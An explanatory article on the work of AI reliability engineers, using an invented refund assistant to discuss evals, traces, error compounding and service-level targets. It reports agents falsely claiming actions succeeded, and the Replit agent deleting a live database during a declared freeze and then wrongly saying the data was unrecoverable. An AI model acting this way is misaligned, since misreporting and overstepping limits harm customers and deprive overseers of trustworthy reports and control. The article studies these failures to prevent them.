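# The Work of AI Reliability Engineers: Evaluation Datasets, Edge-Case Tracking and Human Escalation in Deployed Products

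## What is a deployed AI product, and what does reliability mean for it?

AI reliability engineering is the work of keeping products built on language models working correctly after release. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces text in response. Early products mostly answered questions. Many now look up records, change them and move money, so a mistake can harm a customer even when the conversation went pleasantly. Reliability engineers read records of live use, build tests from the failures they find, and work out which cases should go to a person.

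The model is only one part of what AI reliability engineers look after. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a deployed AI system as data, software, tools, memory and human oversight working together. In one of its examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, even though no single part seems to break.

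The running example is an invented product, a refund assistant for an online shop. Customers message it in a chat window, and it can look up their orders, read the shop's refund policy and issue refunds. Its language model can only produce text, so it is connected to the order database through the harness, ordinary software that gives the model its instructions and the customer's message and then acts on certain kinds of output. When the task requires an order record, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as `find_orders(customer=5521)`. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. An agent is a language model that uses tools in this way over several steps to carry out a task. Engineers test the model and harness together because neither can issue a refund alone.

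Each session leaves a trace, the complete record of messages, tool calls, retrieved documents and results. It also leaves an outcome, the actual state of affairs afterwards. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by writing "Your flight has been booked". The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An eval is a test that gives the product an input and scores what it does. For the refund assistant, an eval might check that a refund record exists with the right order and amount, and that the trace contains a tool call that verified the customer's identity.

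### One refund, from message to database

A customer writes that a kettle ordered last month arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The account has two kettle orders at £34 each, one from last month and one from the spring. If all goes well, the session adds one record to the refunds table for £34 against last month's order and ends with the message "I've refunded £34 to your card. It should arrive within five working days." Every failure in the table below can end with the same message.

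| Step | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The harness assembles instructions, policy and message | It loads last year's policy, with a longer refund window |
| The model calls the order lookup | The tool returns only the oldest orders, and last month's kettle is missing |
| The model picks an order | It picks the kettle from the spring |
| The model checks the policy | The policy requires a photo of the damage, and the model never asks for one |
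| The model asks the customer to confirm | It goes ahead without waiting for the answer |
| The model writes the refund call | It calls a tool that opens a return request but moves no money |
| The payment system carries out the call | The connection drops, and a retry pays the customer twice |
| The model writes the closing message | It writes the message without having made the refund call at all |

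The last row describes a common failure, which Advani (2026) calls false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. Advani counted it in 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions, where a program had compared the final database with the correct one. Of the failed sessions, 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks closed with a false claim that something had happened. Of the 4,029 retail sessions, 895 failed, so about one retail session in ten ended in false success. Among the models, which date from late 2025 and early 2026, the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% to 79%. Advani sorted the closing messages by matching phrases, which is crude, but human readers agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

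An agent can claim success right after receiving an error. In a constructed trace from *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of agent sessions with known faults, the mail tool returns a connection error and the agent says in its next message that the email was sent. When a connection drops, an action may also have succeeded even though its confirmation never arrived. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

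In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how the other rows compare. They built 507 business tasks, including refunds, and checked the database after every attempt. Averaged over 14 models, in about 80% of failures the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an empty lookup, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the agent's change to a record went through but was wrong, for example because the record belonged to someone else.

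Checking the database is also not enough, because a correct refund record doesn't show whether the agent skipped the identity check or disclosed another customer's address. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, therefore scores the trace and the final database together. An agent that promises to freeze a card earns no credit without evidence that the freeze succeeded.

### Why the same request can succeed once and fail the next time

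A language model produces text one small piece, called a token, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The reply to the kettle request may therefore begin with a question about which kettle the customer means on one run and with an assumption on another, and the rest of the reply depends on how it begins.

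Engineers can turn off the random drawing of tokens by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. The results still vary because computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference that small can change which one the model picks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports running every task five times, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, and finding that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it every time. Customers add more variation by wording the same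 request differently, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan".

The share of tasks a model can complete at least once can be much larger than the share it completes every time. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all twenty attempts. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89% of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts and 11% every time. The refund assistant could have either record and still give one flawless demonstration.

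### How errors compound

Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and errors are never corrected. Then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, the eight steps of the kettle refund all succeed about 92% of the time, so about 77 of every thousand requests fail. Twenty steps all succeed about 82% of the time, and at 69 steps the chance that all succeed falls below one half.

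*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the formula to find how many steps a task can have before its success rate drops to a chosen rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. For *s* = 50%, this gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%, so raising accuracy by less than one percentage point makes it feasible to do tasks ten times as long.

Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which chains together dependent calls to software services, GPT-5.5 completed single segments 94.9% of the time on average. If segments succeeded independently, it would complete about 35% of twenty-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Scoring probably explains part of that gap, because long chains did not have to pass every intermediate check required of single segments. Wang and colleagues cite a contrary example, an older coding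 agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain some of that drop, since they produce more failed edits to begin with.

The formula mainly leaves out recovery. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model in which an error enters a clean run with probability 3% at each step, and an uncorrected error becomes an irreversible failure with probability 5% per step. Without recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the agent catches and repairs an existing error with probability 25% per step, about six in ten survive. These probabilities are invented, but they also studied 95 real failed runs, using a language model to annotate them, and found many missed opportunities for recovery. The original error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained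 evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it.

### What a claim of reliability has to contain

Reliability means correct operation over a stated period under stated conditions. "The refund assistant is 97% accurate" is not a reliability claim because it doesn't specify which refunds, months or software version it covers. A usable claim would be that from March to May, for customers who write in English about website orders under £200, at least 98% of refund requests end with the correct database record and no rules broken along the way. Pan and colleagues argue that such a claim holds only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and documented evidence.

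Their definition of failure covers bad processes as well as bad results, so a correct refund that exposed somebody's address would count as a failure. They count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person. A shop that scored every such handover as a failure would reward the assistant for guessing.

Reliability engineers call the range of conditions the operating envelope. It specifies the intended users, the kinds of request, the tools the agent relies on, and how much change or hostile use to expect. The example claim doesn't cover a message in Polish about an order from another marketplace. The assistant may well handle such a message, but we can't use the 98% figure to predict whether it will.

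Evidence of reliability comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it can go out of date. If the shop shortens its refund window, the supplier replaces the model, or the payment tool starts taking amounts in pence instead of pounds, the old results describe an earlier version of the product. Pan and colleagues want engineers to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. It is hard to tell what a change affects, because one new sentence in the instructions can alter an agent's behaviour on requests that seem unrelated to it. Engineers also need to record how many requests the product handles, because forty wrong refunds in a quarter is an error rate of one in ten over 400 requests but one in ten thousand over 400,000.

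A better model is not automatically more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on customer-service tasks and barely any on open-ended research tasks. Their reliability score averages measures of an agent's consistency, its tolerance of rewording and technical faults, and how well its confidence predicts its success. They acknowledge that other choices are possible. The newest models did break fewer rules. Across all the models, the most common violation in customer service was a wrong charge or refund.

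### Two incidents

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that travellers who had already flown could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied in time, and got no refund. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found negligent misrepresentation, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

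The case is important because its reasoning treats a company's responsibility for a chatbot's answer like its responsibility for any other text on its website. It also shows why the definition of failure matters. A check for crashes or unanswered questions would have passed the conversation, because the chatbot answered promptly, on topic and with a link to the right page. Air Canada did not disclose how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence about the error rate of language models.

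The second incident involved an agent that could take actions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which by SaaStr's account held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It then wrote that the data could not be restored. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

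Both accounts repeat the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" at empty query results. That explanation is generated text, like the false statement about recovery, and is worth little as a diagnosis. The way the system was set up explains more. Development work and live customers shared one database, the agent had direct access to it, and the software did not enforce the freeze, which existed only as an instruction that Lemkin had repeated eleven times in capital letters.

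Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post that NDTV reproduced, and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The company announced three changes to the software around the model: separate databases for development and live use, better restoration of earlier states, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit's current documentation confirms that the agent's sessions connect to the development database and that the published application uses another. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

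## What does an AI reliability engineer do from day to day?

Job advertisements give the most detailed public description of the role, although they describe what an employer wants, which may differ from what the new employee ends up doing. Palona AI's *AI Reliability Engineer* (2026) is one of the few to use the exact title. The company makes AI agents for the hospitality industry and calls the job "equal parts DevOps and AI reliability". DevOps is the work of releasing software and running the servers it depends on. In the AI half of the job, the engineer monitors live conversations for falling quality, writes tests for what the agents say, and blocks the release of versions that do badly. Some of the tests use ordinary code to grade the output, and others use a language model, called an AI judge. Applicants need Python and two years of software engineering, but experience with language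 models is only a preference.

LangChain's *Agent Reliability Engineer, GTM* (2026) describes a narrower job, looking after one agent that the company's own sales and marketing ("go-to-market", or GTM) staff use. The engineer watches for errors, slow runs, expensive runs and silent failures, ideally before a salesperson notices them. They sort incoming problems, fix the small ones, run the test suite every week, and turn real bugs into permanent regression tests. They also track costs and write a weekly report on the agent's health. LangChain wants Python, SQL (the database query language), experience of running language-model applications, and "healthy skepticism about metrics". The job is partly marketing, because LangChain sells monitoring and testing software and wants the engineer to write about using it.

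A similar title can mean a very different job. Lenovo (2026) advertised for an "AI Reliability Operations Engineer" to watch dashboards for its personal assistant Qira, follow written procedures when an alert goes off, and pass the problem to the right engineers. The duties do not include building tests. Lenovo prefers applicants who can work nights, weekends and holidays, and the pay is about half of LangChain's.

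Some jobs involve this work without having "reliability" in the title. Notion's *Model Behavior Engineer* (2026) would read live transcripts, trace problems to their causes, build evaluation datasets and correct the instructions given to the model. Notion tells applicants, "You won't spend your days writing code." The *AI Engineer, Quality (Evals)* job at Fieldguide, whose agents do audit work, involves more engineering, including building a system that can test a newly released model on every critical task within hours. abra R&D combines evaluation and reliability in one title, "AI Evaluation & Reliability Engineer". That job is on a team that builds a database for AI agents and requires at least four years' experience.

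| Employer | Posted | Pay per year | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palona AI | March 2026 | Not stated | Servers and releases, plus tests of agent quality |
| LangChain | September 2026 | $150,000–190,000 | Health, cost and quality of one internal agent |
| Lenovo | May 2026 | $80,000–90,000 | Watching alerts and escalating incidents |
| Notion | February 2026 | $98,000–140,000 | Live data, test sets and model instructions |
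| Fieldguide | Undated | $170,000–220,000 | Shared evaluation software and test sets |
| abra R&D | Undated | Not stated | AI judges, metrics and agents that test other agents |

Six advertisements are too few to establish a typical salary, but they suggest that pay depends more on how much software the person builds than on the job title.

### How common are these jobs?

There seems to be no sound count of AI reliability engineers. The nearest comparison is with prompt engineers, another new and much-discussed job. In *Prompt Engineer*, Vu (2025) examined 20,662 LinkedIn postings for prompt engineers and four established data and AI roles, of which 72 (about 0.35%) were for prompt engineers. A similar search for "AI reliability engineer" would miss the jobs at Notion and Fieldguide but include Lenovo's.

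Broader statistics don't help much. Indeed Hiring Lab found that US job postings mentioning AI were more than 130% above their pre-pandemic level by the end of 2025, but that includes any job whose description mentions AI. According to the hiring-software company Ashby, most postings still leave AI out of the job title. ZipRecruiter's *Ai Reliability Engineer* (2026) gives an average salary of $117,973, but this probably mixes different kinds of work, because the listings on the same page include a principal site reliability engineer, a senior version of a job that existed long before language models.

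Many of the people who do this work have no special title. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who evaluate language-model products (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Six were researchers, four designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two marketers. The interviewers deliberately chose a varied group, so these proportions don't show the makeup of the industry as a whole. Twelve of the 19 described starting with informal trial and error, which several called "vibe checks", and 17 collected feedback from users. Only three were using AI judges.

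### A working week for the refund assistant

The week below and its numbers are invented. The tasks come mostly from LangChain's list of duties and Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals*, a collection of answers to questions from their course for engineers and product managers. Suppose the assistant handles 3,000 refund requests a week.

On Monday the engineer triages the weekend's fourteen reports, sorting them by urgency and by who should deal with them. Five are from customers who dislike the shop's 30-day refund window. The engineer sends those to the product manager because the assistant applied the policy correctly. Six concern a broken link in the confirmation emails, which another team maintains. The last three are from customers who say the assistant promised them a refund they haven't received.

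The engineer finds no refund record for any of the three and asks support staff to pay them by hand. To find other customers in the same position, the engineer queries last week's sessions for closing messages that promised a refund where the refunds table has no matching record. The query returns eleven sessions, including the original three, so eight more customers are waiting for money and haven't complained yet.

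On Tuesday the engineer reads those eleven traces and nine others picked at random. Husain and Shankar suggest reading 10 to 20 traces in an ordinary week, and at least 100 new ones in a larger review every two to four weeks. All eleven customers had paid partly with a gift card. For such orders the refund tool returns `status: needs_approval`, which means the assistant should pass the case to a member of staff. Instead, the assistant told each customer the refund was on its way. Nobody had explained the status in its instructions. The engineer also finds a separate problem in one of the random traces, where the assistant asks for a photo the customer has already sent.

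On Wednesday, the engineer turns the gift-card bug into a regression test. They create a refund tool that returns `needs_approval` and a test database with one £34 order, of which the customer paid £20 by gift card and £14 by bank card. The test begins with a real customer's message, with the name and order number changed. To pass, the assistant must leave the refunds table empty, put the case in the staff queue, and tell the customer that somebody still has to approve the refund. Code can check the table and the queue, but a person or an AI judge has to check the message.

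Before fixing anything, the engineer runs the test ten times on the current version, and it fails nine times. If it had passed every time, the test would probably not be reproducing the bug. The engineer then adds a line to the instructions explaining the status, and the test passes all ten times.

On Thursday the engineer runs all 240 test cases on the corrected version, and seven that passed last week now fail. In five of them the assistant hands ordinary card refunds to staff, apparently because the new line has made it too cautious. The sixth is a grading error, because the grader expected "£34.00" and the assistant wrote "£34". The seventh passes on a second run. The engineer rewrites the line and runs all the cases again before releasing anything.

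That afternoon the engineer and a senior member of the support team review 30 of the week's 180 escalations, the cases the assistant passed to staff. They agree the assistant could have finished eight of the 30 itself. In three others it left out the order number, so the customer had to start again.

Friday's report covers cost and quality. The model cost £210 for the week, or 7p per request. Each escalation takes about £3 of staff time, so the week's 180 escalations cost about £540. A model at half the price would save £105 a week, but if it caused 40 more escalations, the shop would spend about £120 more on staff time and lose money overall.

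The quality figures also need care. The assistant closed 2,820 of the 3,000 requests without staff, but that 94% overstates its success because it includes the eleven customers who received false promises and anyone who gave up halfway through. Husain and Shankar recommend a short written account of what changed, the likely causes and what to do next, because in their experience a dashboard leaves readers to work out what matters.

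When a supplier releases a new model, testing it may take up most of the week. Before a large change, a team may also run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen customers get the new version and the rest keep the old one. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a team that worked this way on five live support agents, for tasks such as card management and debt. The team first tested changes in simulated conversations and measured how much its human raters agreed. It then ran A/B tests with real customers and reported higher satisfaction for all five agents than for the older support system. The team was evaluating its own product, but live customers' ratings are harder to skew in the team's favour than results on a test set it wrote itself.

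### Who supplies what

An engineer alone could not have handled the gift-card bug well. Support staff supplied the first reports and paid the customers. A domain expert from the payments team had to explain why a split payment needs approval. The product manager decided what the assistant should tell customers about the delay. The engineer found the affected sessions, built the test and changed the instructions.

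People often disagree about what counts as a good answer, and Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to give one domain expert the final say, perhaps a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot. Engineers and product managers should still read traces together at the start, because engineers tend to notice failed tool calls and product managers tend to notice confusing replies or missing features. The expert should judge the outcome, such as whether the customer has an appointment, and doesn't need to know which tool call produced it. Husain and Shankar also warn against hiring an outside firm to label failures, because outside labellers don't know the product well and the people who could fix it never see what went wrong. They describe their advice as opinions about what works in most cases.

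Engineers can also be wrong about what users want. A researcher on in-car voice systems told van der Maden and colleagues about sessions in which the model did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff watching thought it was a bug, but the users were delighted and believed the system had done just what they asked.

A company with several AI products also has to decide whether each team builds its own tests. Anthropic tried various arrangements and settled on a central evals team that owns the shared software, while product teams and domain experts write most of the test cases and run them. It argues that the people closest to users are best placed to define success. A support manager at the shop may know that gift-card refunds need approval, but probably doesn't know how to reset a test database between runs, which the shared software can handle. Anthropic encourages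 product managers and salespeople to write test cases with its coding agent, Claude Code, and submit them as proposed changes to the code. It doesn't report how the other arrangements performed, and it has an unusually large supply of AI engineers, so its experience may not apply to other companies.

Notion seems to divide the work in a similar way. Besides its model behaviour engineers, it has a team that builds evaluation software for its other AI engineers. Notion's *Software Engineer, AI Dev Velocity* gives the team's aim as making evals "easy to create, cheap to run, and hard to ignore". At a shop with a single refund assistant, one engineer would probably do both jobs.

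### How teams with live agents check them

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied what teams with live agents were doing between April and November 2025. The researchers interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each, 14 with agents in full production and six in final pilots. They also ran a 47-question online survey, which received 306 valid responses. The main results use only the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so figures are often based on far fewer than 86 answers.

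| Finding | Share | Number of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| An AI judge checks it | 52% | The same 31 |
| Fixed rules check it | 42% | The same 31 |
| The agent runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| The team has no benchmark set | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Core technical performance, including reliability, is the hardest problem | 38% | 29 survey responses |

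The 74% figure represents 23 of 31 respondents. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Respondents could tick several methods, so the figure shows how many used human checking. It doesn't show how many relied on it most, although the study's summary says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". Twelve of the 31 combined human checking with an AI judge. Every interviewed team that used an AI judge also had people review some of the results. In two of these teams, experts received the answers the judge had rated with low confidence, plus a random sample of those it had rated with high confidence.

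Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues use "benchmark set" to mean a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs, which is close to an evaluation dataset. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live product. The other five had built their own, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Teams in regulated fields had to pay experts to write examples because no public data existed, and two reported months of collecting and labelling.

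Limiting the number of steps is a way to get reliable results from an unreliable agent. In 47% of the 60 systems, the agent ran fewer than five steps before a person intervened. The interviewed teams gave similar reasons for other restrictions, such as letting an agent write a bug report but not change the live system. The person who intervenes may be a user, so the refund assistant asking the customer which kettle to refund might count as an intervention.

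These percentages don't reliably represent the whole industry, because Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues recruited people through their own professional networks, an online course, social media and events about AI agents. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and companies with failed projects had little reason to take part. The researchers present the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study is also a year old, and some of the teams were using models that newer ones have since surpassed, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

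Another difficulty in applying the results to the refund assistant is that 52% of 67 systems mainly served a company's own employees, while 40% served outside customers. In the interviews, human checking often meant that an expert approved the agent's suggestion before anything happened, as when an engineer carries out a repair the agent recommends. The refund assistant pays customers directly, so nobody checks most of its refunds in advance, and its engineers must rely more on tests and on reading traces afterwards.

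### How much of the time goes on evaluation?

Husain and Shankar report spending 60 to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in the projects they have worked on. Error analysis means reading traces, writing down what went wrong, and grouping and counting the failures. They expect most of that effort to go into understanding failures and less into building automated checks.

This estimate comes from two practitioners' own experience. They don't say how many projects it covers or whether anyone recorded the hours. They also teach a paid course on evaluation, and clients with serious quality problems are probably more likely to ask for their help. Because they compare evaluation to debugging and treat it as part of development, most of the engineer's hypothetical week would count as evaluation, including the hours spent fixing the gift-card bug.

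A study of teams at Microsoft, which van der Maden and colleagues cite, drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses and found that 76.6% of effort went on manual testing. That looks similar to Husain and Shankar's figure, but manual testing is only one part of what they count, and Microsoft's teams are not typical of companies that build on language models. Both figures make it plausible that evaluation takes up much of the work on these products, but neither is a safe basis for deciding how many engineers the shop should hire.

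## How does the work differ from conventional software testing?

Suppose the shop has a rule that refunds over £100 need approval from a member of staff. In conventional software, a programmer might write the rule as a function that takes an amount in pence and returns true or false:

```
def needs_approval(pence):
    return pence > 10_000
```

A tester can state the right answer for every possible input to a conventional function such as `needs_approval`, which should return true only for numbers above 10,000. Two checks at the boundary cover most of what needs testing: `needs_approval(10_000)` must return false and `needs_approval(10_001)` must return true. If somebody types `>=` instead of `>`, the first check fails on every run until somebody corrects it.

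The same rule applies to the refund assistant. If a customer writes that a £140 coffee machine leaks and asks for the money back, the assistant should issue no refund, pass the case to staff and tell the customer why, as in the gift-card test. To check this, the engineer needs a test database, a way to grade the message and more than one run.

| | The function | The refund assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
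| Input | One whole number | Anything a customer might write |
| Correct result | True or false | One database state, with any of countless acceptable messages |
| Verdict | Pass or fail after one run | A success rate over several runs |
| Source of the rule | The written policy | The written policy, plus cases that engineers find in traces |
| What can change the result | An edit to the shop's code | Also an edit to the instructions, or a new model from the supplier |

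### Why the second test is harder

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a result is acceptable. The function's oracle is a comparison with true or false, but the assistant's closing message has no single correct text to compare it with. "A colleague will check this today" and "Refunds this size need a second pair of eyes, so I've passed it on" are both acceptable, while "That's all sorted for you" is wrong. Testers call the difficulty of stating or computing the right answer the test oracle problem. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) describe correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", because the same request can produce different, equally acceptable responses.

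*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that a bad oracle can reject valid behaviour or miss a defect. The grader that required "£34.00" rejected a valid answer, "£34". A grader that only looked for the word "approval" would miss a defect if the assistant wrote "No approval needed, your refund is on its way". This is much less of a problem for the outcome, which code can check exactly, so it makes sense to test as much as possible in the database.

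The assistant may also obey the rule on one run and break it on the next. Conventional testers call a test with inconsistent results flaky, and they often blame the test. Here the inconsistency is in the product, so customers will see it too. If the assistant breaks the rule one time in twenty, a single run passes 95% of the time, and ten runs all pass about 60% of the time.

In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) distinguish an atomic oracle, which judges one run, from an aggregated oracle, which combines the verdicts on several runs. The right way to combine them depends on the requirement. One unapproved £140 refund should fail the whole test, but a politeness test may pass if most runs do. None of the three popular open-source testing tools they examined could combine the results of repeated runs of the same input.

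An overall success rate can also stay steady while individual results change. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 requirements three times. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

Once customers start using the product, they raise cases that the shop hasn't decided how to handle under the £100 rule. One customer returns two £60 lamps in the same message. Another is told that a £140 refund needs approval and replies, "Just give me £99 now, then." The function has the same gap, but a web form that only refunds whole orders would prevent the second case, while a chat window allows it. An engineer finds the exchange in a trace, the product manager decides how to handle it, and the engineer adds a line to the instructions and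 a test case.

These additions can make the instructions very long over time. Of 33 deployed agents in the survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, about half had instructions under 500 tokens, but four had more than 10,000. Their interviews suggest that instructions usually grow long as teams add exceptions, policy limits and specialist knowledge.

Testers of the function can divide its inputs into two groups, up to 10,000 pence and above, and expect it to treat every number in a group alike. Customers' messages are harder to group. "refund pls", an angry paragraph with one digit of the order number wrong, and a polite request in Welsh may all concern the same coffee machine, but a product that handles one correctly may fail on the others. Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, doesn't help much, because two differently worded messages can run the same lines. Huo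 and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent's tests are sufficient. Teams decide for themselves, for example by grouping similar queries or sampling traces.

Finally, the function will give the same answers next year unless somebody edits it. The assistant depends on a model that runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can update or withdraw it. Conventional programs depend on other people's code too, but a team can usually keep a copy of the old version. Dobslaw and colleagues treat any change to the model, settings or instructions as creating a new system to test. One team that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed kept older models running alongside newer ones because upgrades could break its agent's workflows.

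### What carries over

The best way to enforce the £100 rule is to have the refund tool call `needs_approval` itself and block any payment that needs approval, whatever the model outputs. The two boundary checks then cover the payment limit, and the harder test only has to check whether the assistant hands over the case and explains the delay. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Build Reliable AI Agent Systems for Production* (2026), Angie Jones recommends that the model propose an action and ordinary software check whether it is allowed. Salesforce's *How to Build Reliable AI Agents* attributes a large improvement to moving arithmetic and scheduling out of the model, since those tasks need the same answer every time.

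Tools and permission checks still need unit tests, which test a small piece of code on its own. Block's *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents* describes how its engineers test code that normally calls a model. They replace the model with a stand-in that returns prewritten responses, so the test is fast and gives the same result every time. They can also make the stand-in return errors that are hard to trigger in a real model. For longer conversations, they record a real session once and replay it. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) uses similar stand-ins to apply regression testing to agents, along with test-driven development, in which programmers write the test before the code.

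Agent developers often do too little testing of the ordinary code around the model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents and found that the existing tests ran, on average, 49% of the code and 44% of the parts of the harness that handle the model's output. When the researchers planted artificial faults in those parts, the tests caught only about a third. Their test generator found 122 real bugs, 88 of them previously unknown.

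Continuous integration, the practice of running tests automatically whenever a programmer submits a change, also carries over, but practitioners disagree about which tests to include. Block excludes tests with live models because they are too slow, expensive and flaky, and runs them on demand instead. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends blocking deployment if any layer of tests fails. For the shop, a reasonable compromise is to run the unit tests on every change and the full set before every release. At 7p a session, its 240 test cases cost about £17 to run once and £170 to run ten times each, which is a lot for every small edit but affordable once a week.

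Engineers still take turns being on call to respond to alerts, but many of the assistant's failures don't trigger one. The gift-card bug wouldn't have set one off, because every session ended normally. The engineer could turn the query that found the affected customers into an alert.

Such checks can fail silently too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of a live agent system, describes 67 checks that had been running on empty text for months. The study recommends planting violations to confirm that the checks catch them.

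### An error budget for wrong refunds

A service level objective (SLO) is a target level of reliability for a service, which Google's *Implementing SLOs* puts at the core of site reliability engineering. Teams often measure reliability as good events divided by valid events. An error budget is the number of failures that the target allows:

*B* = (1 − SLO) × *N*

where *N* is the number of events in the period. A team with budget left can keep releasing changes, and a team that has used it up works on reliability first. The target is below 100% on purpose. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that beyond a certain point extra reliability slows development and raises costs, while users barely notice because their phone or network fails more often than the service.

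Suppose the shop's web server receives 12,000 requests in four weeks and has an SLO of 99.5%. Its error budget is 0.005 × 12,000 = 60 failed requests. When the server fails to handle a request, it normally returns an error code and logs the failure, so a program can count failures almost exactly.

The refund assistant also handles 12,000 requests in four weeks, so the same target allows 60 wrong refund decisions. *The CASE Framework* (2026) applies this formula to agents and counts policy breaches and mistaken actions as well as conventional failures. But a wrong refund can look just like a correct one in the log. In Jones's example, an agent reads a mistyped support ticket and changes the address on account 132 instead of account 123, and the customer database records the update as successful.

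Complaints won't reveal every wrong decision. *Energy as a Service-Level Objective* (2026) observes that conventional reliability measures usually describe something users notice. But a customer who receives £20 too much may notice and not report it. The engineer could instead read 200 randomly chosen sessions. If two contain wrong decisions, the best estimate for all 12,000 is 120, twice the budget. With so few errors in the sample, however, the true number could plausibly be below 20 or above 400, so the engineer can't tell whether the assistant has exceeded its budget.

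An automatic grader could check all 12,000 sessions. But if it wrongly flagged 1% of the correct decisions, it would raise nearly 120 false alarms, again twice the budget.

Some errors are easy to count. A query can find every refund over £100 without an approval record, and the shop can reasonably require that there are none. It would make sense to track these separately from errors that need judgement, and large losses separately from small ones, since a plain count gives a £2 overpayment the same weight as £900 sent to a stranger. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) proposes that service contracts for agents also specify how much uncertainty is tolerable and how to measure the coverage of checks. For the shop, that would mean reporting the number of wrong refunds together with the number of sessions checked.

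### Earlier ways of testing without a known answer

The oracle problem is much older than language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) discusses a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Checking that no shorter route exists is impractical. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal that from B to A. If the program gives two different distances, the tester knows it has a bug without knowing the right answer.

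Metamorphic testing generalises this idea by checking metamorphic relations, which are rules for how two outputs must be related when their inputs are related in a certain way. For the refund assistant, rewording the request should leave the refund record unchanged. However, an assistant that always refunds the £140 without approval would also pass this test. Because the assistant varies from run to run, the engineer should compare success rates for the two wordings, not one run of each.

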